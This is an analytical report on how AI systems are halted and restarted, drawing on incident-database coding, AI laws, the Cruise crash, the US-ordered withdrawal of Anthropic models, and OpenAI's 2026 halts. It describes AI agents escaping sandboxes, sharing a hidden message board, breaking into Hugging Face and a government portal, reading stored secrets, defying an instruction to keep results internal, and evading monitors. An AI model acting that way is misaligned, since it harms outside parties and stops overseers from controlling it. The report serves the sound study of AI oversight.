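Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%).

When an AI system was stopped, an institution usually did it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies ordered 58 halts, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. An automatic or built-in stop worked in only 32 cases.

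Perez then considered what could have stopped the other systems. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had the means and the authority but didn't use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases and authority in five. Agentic systems were still stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%.

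Two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, did the first round of coding without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, though it tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had written beforehand. He also picked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

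The 80% is not the share of dangerous systems that were left running. The "no stop" cases include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that was over in an instant, and a security robot that ran into a child at a shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database also contains few cases in which someone switched a system off before it hurt anybody, because people seldom report them.

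The split between law and technology depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez classed deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, though he accepts that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 legal cases as technical would make technology the more common gap, and 236 of the 506 involved harm from information. The finding about agentic systems doesn't depend much on that decision, but it rests on very few cases. Of the 30 cases where the technology was lacking, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the data provide little evidence about the kind of agent that AIR is meant to stop.

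Resistance to being stopped was even rarer, and Perez found two cases. In 2022 a robotaxi drove away from a police officer, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political theme into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and one from Vietnam. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, so the proportion would be higher if those counted as one. None of the 40 gives a full account of when a stopped system may run again.

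The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the button. But authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the stop button, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

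Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closer to an incident trigger. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency may also order a suspension or recall.

American states mostly require reports. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, oblige developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer, but give nobody the power to stop a model. California's AI Transparency Act does require a kind of stop. If a company that licenses an AI system alters it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the company's licence within 96 hours.

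A California bill that never became law had nearly all the parts of a halting threshold. If a chatbot user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut systems down, but Congress has not passed it. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September has no provision for halting a system.

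Legal authority would not be enough to stop an agent whose parts belong to different firms. One company may run the model, another the program that uses it and a third the servers. If the model's developer cuts off access, the payments and messages that the agent has already sent still go through. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Perez found no law that provides for halting an agent at several of these points at once.

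### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could stop driverless cars because it issues their permits. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi ran into her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Engineers had programmed the pull-over as a safe way to end a journey after a collision, which shows why a law that requires a "safe state" needs to define the term.

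The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that, the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that staff meant to mislead the department, but it harshly criticized the company's leadership. In a separate federal case later that year, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash.

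The legal power worked, but the halt came three weeks after the crash, partly because the regulator depended on the operator for evidence. A rule requiring operators to hand over the complete recording within a day would have removed most of the dispute. The department's two main grounds for the suspension were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It was right to treat the misrepresentation as serious in itself, because a regulator can't count incidents if it can't trust the reports.

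The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return. The cars never returned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

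The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national security finding and has not published the order, so Perez relies largely on Anthropic's statements. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do much the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a process set out in law.

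The models would have stayed available under a rule that required confirmed harm before a halt. Ortega's definition would count the method as an incident if it weakened a claim that the filters worked, but the government would still have had to decide whether the incident justified a halt. American law gave officials no power designed for that decision, so they used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

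Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, but blocking one known method is weak evidence of protection against methods nobody has found yet. Neither the government nor any law had set out in advance how well the safeguards had to work before the models could return, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter met a sensible standard or whether the halt was necessary.

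## Halts and restarts at AI companies in 2026

The US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but AI companies also halted some of their own work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI did so several times, most prominently after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Each time, OpenAI also decided when to restart.

### The signals before the breach

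Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can attack computer systems. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have no access to the internet. OpenAI turns off some of its usual safeguards for these tests because the safeguards would hide what the model can do.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server in May, although they were supposed to work separately. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

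The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it with the known weakness fixed, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, agents reached the internet again by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while searching for answers to the test.

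The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, says "should have". The stronger wording is easier to defend, because staff had evidence of trouble in May, in June and on 5 July.

Under the expected-cost rule, even a small chance of a breach justified a halt on 27 June, because an evaluation can run again the next day. The decision to continue is partly excusable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things and an alert may only show that the test is working. But their target was the software in the test, and this alert came from the network around it. A tripwire for any activity outside the sandbox would have spared the on-call staff this judgement.

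The restart on 7 July resembles the one at the Salem nuclear plant, where staff corrected the faults they had found but missed the most important one. The leaders who handled the server failure didn't know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had in June. Rebuilding the server wiped the notes. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the board and the internet connection were working, and that model's agents set up a new board the day after the restart.

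### How long it took to stop the model

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. On 20 July the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach and blocked the test completely.

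The halt then widened in steps. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which was little used. That version had still been available during the six days when the record showed a complete halt.

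A company that runs copies of a model in many places can stop only the copies it knows about. OpenAI is building a tool that will let responders find and halt evaluations by the type of agent or task.

CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI itself decided which work could restart.

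### The model OpenAI had already taken offline

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an earlier halt that went better. Staff had been trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. It once spent an hour getting around its sandbox to post results on a public website, as the task's instructions said to do, although staff had told it to send them only to an internal chat. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

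OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions rather than each action alone. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

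A replay is a sensible test before a restart because it checks the repair against the failures that caused the halt. But this one used few cases, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. OpenAI also rated the severity of its own monitor's misses. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine if it had not timed out. That rating is reasonable if severity means the harm done, but not if it means how badly the safeguard failed, because the monitor let the command through and only the timeout stopped it.

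The monitor can pause the model's work, and the user can let it continue if the alarm was false. The user also wants the work finished, so relying on them to decide on a restart is a weak check on anything serious, though it is probably unavoidable for small interruptions.

### The two-week pause in August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

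OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing training. One was the Hugging Face breach. The other was that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the policy already called for a pause at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent.

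OpenAI cited both its written policy and the breach as reasons for the pause, so it is hard to tell which one caused it. The company may have followed a limit it had set in advance, at least for part of its work, or it may have improvised a halt after an accident. The pause is therefore only weak evidence that the written policy binds OpenAI.

Work restarted one workload at a time, as each met new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems. The requirements were strictest for Astra and for anything related to cyberattacks, and safety research moved to the new environments first. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. A gradual restart limits the damage if one of the repairs is wrong, and it gives every research team a reason to finish its upgrades. But dozens of small approvals attract less scrutiny than one large one. For its largest run,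 OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't say how much would be enough.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a rule for the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed proof that the run was safe to continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

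Suppose a company receives 100 such alerts, of which two are real. Within 30 minutes, staff can confirm one of the real alerts and rule out 80% of the false ones.

| Rule | Real alerts that lead to a halt | False alerts that lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halt only if staff confirm the alert | 1 of 2 | 0 of 98 |
| Halt unless staff show it is false | 2 of 2 | About 20 of 98 |

Halting by default causes about 20 unnecessary pauses and prevents one missed trip. It is worthwhile if a missed trip does more than 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, which is very likely when the pause delays an evaluation by a few hours and the missed trip is a break-in at another company. If better diagnostic tools let staff clear 95% of false alerts in time, there would be only about five unnecessary pauses.

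OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up the activity, so an agent could keep going for about an hour before it is halted. A halt within an hour would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face early, since they took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator control of several clusters. On 19 July, a halt within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

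OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is a generous test because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

The rule also relies on people to halt the activity, including researchers who may have to stop their own experiments. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants automatic shutdown for all severe cases. Until then, much depends on how the monitor rates an alert, because the 30-minute deadline applies only to alerts at the highest severity level.

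This monitoring uses small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it covers. The share of the company's total computing is smaller, since many workloads need no such monitoring. Where monitoring applies and the number of chips is fixed, computers that used to do 100 units of work can now do about 83, because the monitors use the rest.

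If a company spends $100 million a year on monitored inference, it pays another $20 million for the monitoring. This is worthwhile if it prevents one $200 million incident every ten years. Unlike the cost of a halt, this cost continues on days when nothing goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to reduce it after a quiet period. They can easily do so by having the small detectors pass fewer cases to the larger systems, but the larger systems only check the cases they are passed. If the detectors catch 90% of real problems and the larger systems confirm 90% of those, together they catch 81% of real problems.

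### The incident of 20 September

About a month later, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions. Its task was to find information about a blog post's author using only a stored copy of the web. Instead, it reached the live internet and sent at least 18 questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

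OpenAI's safety case for the run had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it that day. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a reviewer began to look at it three minutes later. But OpenAI then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitor had sometimes rated the severity too low. Some alerts had been misread as failed attempts because the agent didn't get the information it was after, although it had got out.

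The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch. If the alert was of the most severe kind, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. If it wasn't, the rule did not cover an agent that had reached the live internet, which would be a serious gap.

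The confusion shows a risk of combining an automatic halt with a human one. If the automatic halt fails, people may take the lack of a halt as a sign that nothing is wrong. Chemical plants reduce this risk with valves that close when they lose power. Similarly, a training run could continue only while it receives a regular signal that the monitoring and shutdown systems are working. This would interrupt expensive runs whenever the signal failed for a harmless reason, but it would also stop a run if the shutdown system broke.

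OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It reacted much more strongly than in June, even though sending questions to a chatbot does little harm. The pause fits the case for a tripwire, because a single event had shown that a trusted safeguard didn't work. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training already penalised this behaviour.

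OpenAI's incident report dates the incident to 20 September. Some news reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give 2 September, which is probably a typing error. OpenAI's post of 23 October, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start on 20 September. The headline of Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, from 26 September, places the escape "last weekend", and 20 September was a Sunday. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

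### What OpenAI checked before the restart

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The tests followed weeks of security work in July and August, which Kahn describes as insufficient. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

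The company reported that none of the routes to the internet it had found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. Those routes could still include some that take effort to use and some that the monitors would detect. Detecting an escape helps only if someone then stops the run, which took hours in September.

OpenAI also barred internet access when it restarted training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agent that escaped in September wasn't supposed to have internet access either, so the ban's effectiveness depends on the controls that enforce it. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should be enough to prevent the same escape.

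On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, which bears directly on the assumption that monitoring would detect an escape. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

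### Anthropic's halt and its later delay

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations from 23 July and later restarted only some of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company still maintained that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The halt is consistent with that claim if Anthropic meant only pauses in training. But a company needs evaluations to find out how dangerous its models are, so a long halt would leave it with less evidence for deciding whether to stop other activities.

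On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no incident had caused the delay, so by his account no incident threshold had tripped. The advantage of such a delay is that nobody has to detect an event and classify it correctly first, which is where OpenAI's response failed in June. It is harder for outsiders to evaluate, though, because they have no recorded event to compare with a limit and no repair whose completion would show that the delay should end.

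### Two readings of the halts

Supporters of voluntary halts can cite OpenAI, which paused without being ordered to and reported great cost and delays to its research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so slowed its own progress. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi also praised the halt and OpenAI's candour about it.

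OpenAI also became faster to react. The halt of 19 July came nearly eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. In September, the halt came less than three hours after the escape, even with a broken shutdown system. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because a single agent on the internet is easier to recognise than a slow build-up across many runs. But the September pause also covered far more work in response to a far less harmful event, which suggests that the company had become more willing to stop.

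Critics can argue that a company can prove little about safety if it sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and decides when to restart. The controls that OpenAI tightened in August failed in September. Thezvi warns that a company that keeps patching individual failures without correcting the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

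OpenAI also largely controls what enters the record. Its officials knew that agents had taken over a disused German wiki site in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since begun to publish such cases, but its own safety and alignment teams investigate and assess them.

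Other events were recorded late. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. So when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July, it relied on a record that omitted at least one serious incident from the previous month. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

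The critics have the stronger argument about restarts. A costly halt is good evidence that a company takes a problem seriously, but the company can still misjudge whether it has solved the problem, as OpenAI did on 7 July. But it would be unfair to treat OpenAI as worse than its rivals because its failures are better known. Many of the details, including the failed shutdown, come from its own reports, and a company that publishes nothing can look safer than it is.

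OpenAI could answer much of the criticism without giving up control of its research. It could publish how many top-level alerts it receives and how often staff meet the 30-minute deadline. Before a restart, it could also state which tests the new controls must pass and let METR or Redwood check the repairs. Outside checks would lengthen a pause, and few outsiders know the systems well enough to do them quickly. But after an 11-day pause in which its own agents repeatedly broke out, a few more days for an independent check would probably have been justified.

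The table compares OpenAI's halts, all of which the company decided on itself.

| Halt | What OpenAI recorded | What stopped | Basis for the restart | How long | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before July | Repeated attempts to get around restrictions | Internal access to the model | Replay of earlier failures with new safeguards | Exact length not published | OpenAI |
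| Server failure, 5 July | Agents with administrator control of a server | Cyber evaluations | Rebuilt server with the known weakness closed | Two days | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach, 19 July | Unusual account activity, then a link to the breach | ExploitGym, the main model and other risky research work | Case-by-case approval under stricter controls | Varied by workload | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood investigating the incident |
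| Reinforcement learning pause, announced 18 August | The breach and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Internet escape, 20 September | An agent on the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Closed gap and further red-teaming | 11 days | OpenAI; METR and Redwood had not verified fixes for weaknesses they found separately |
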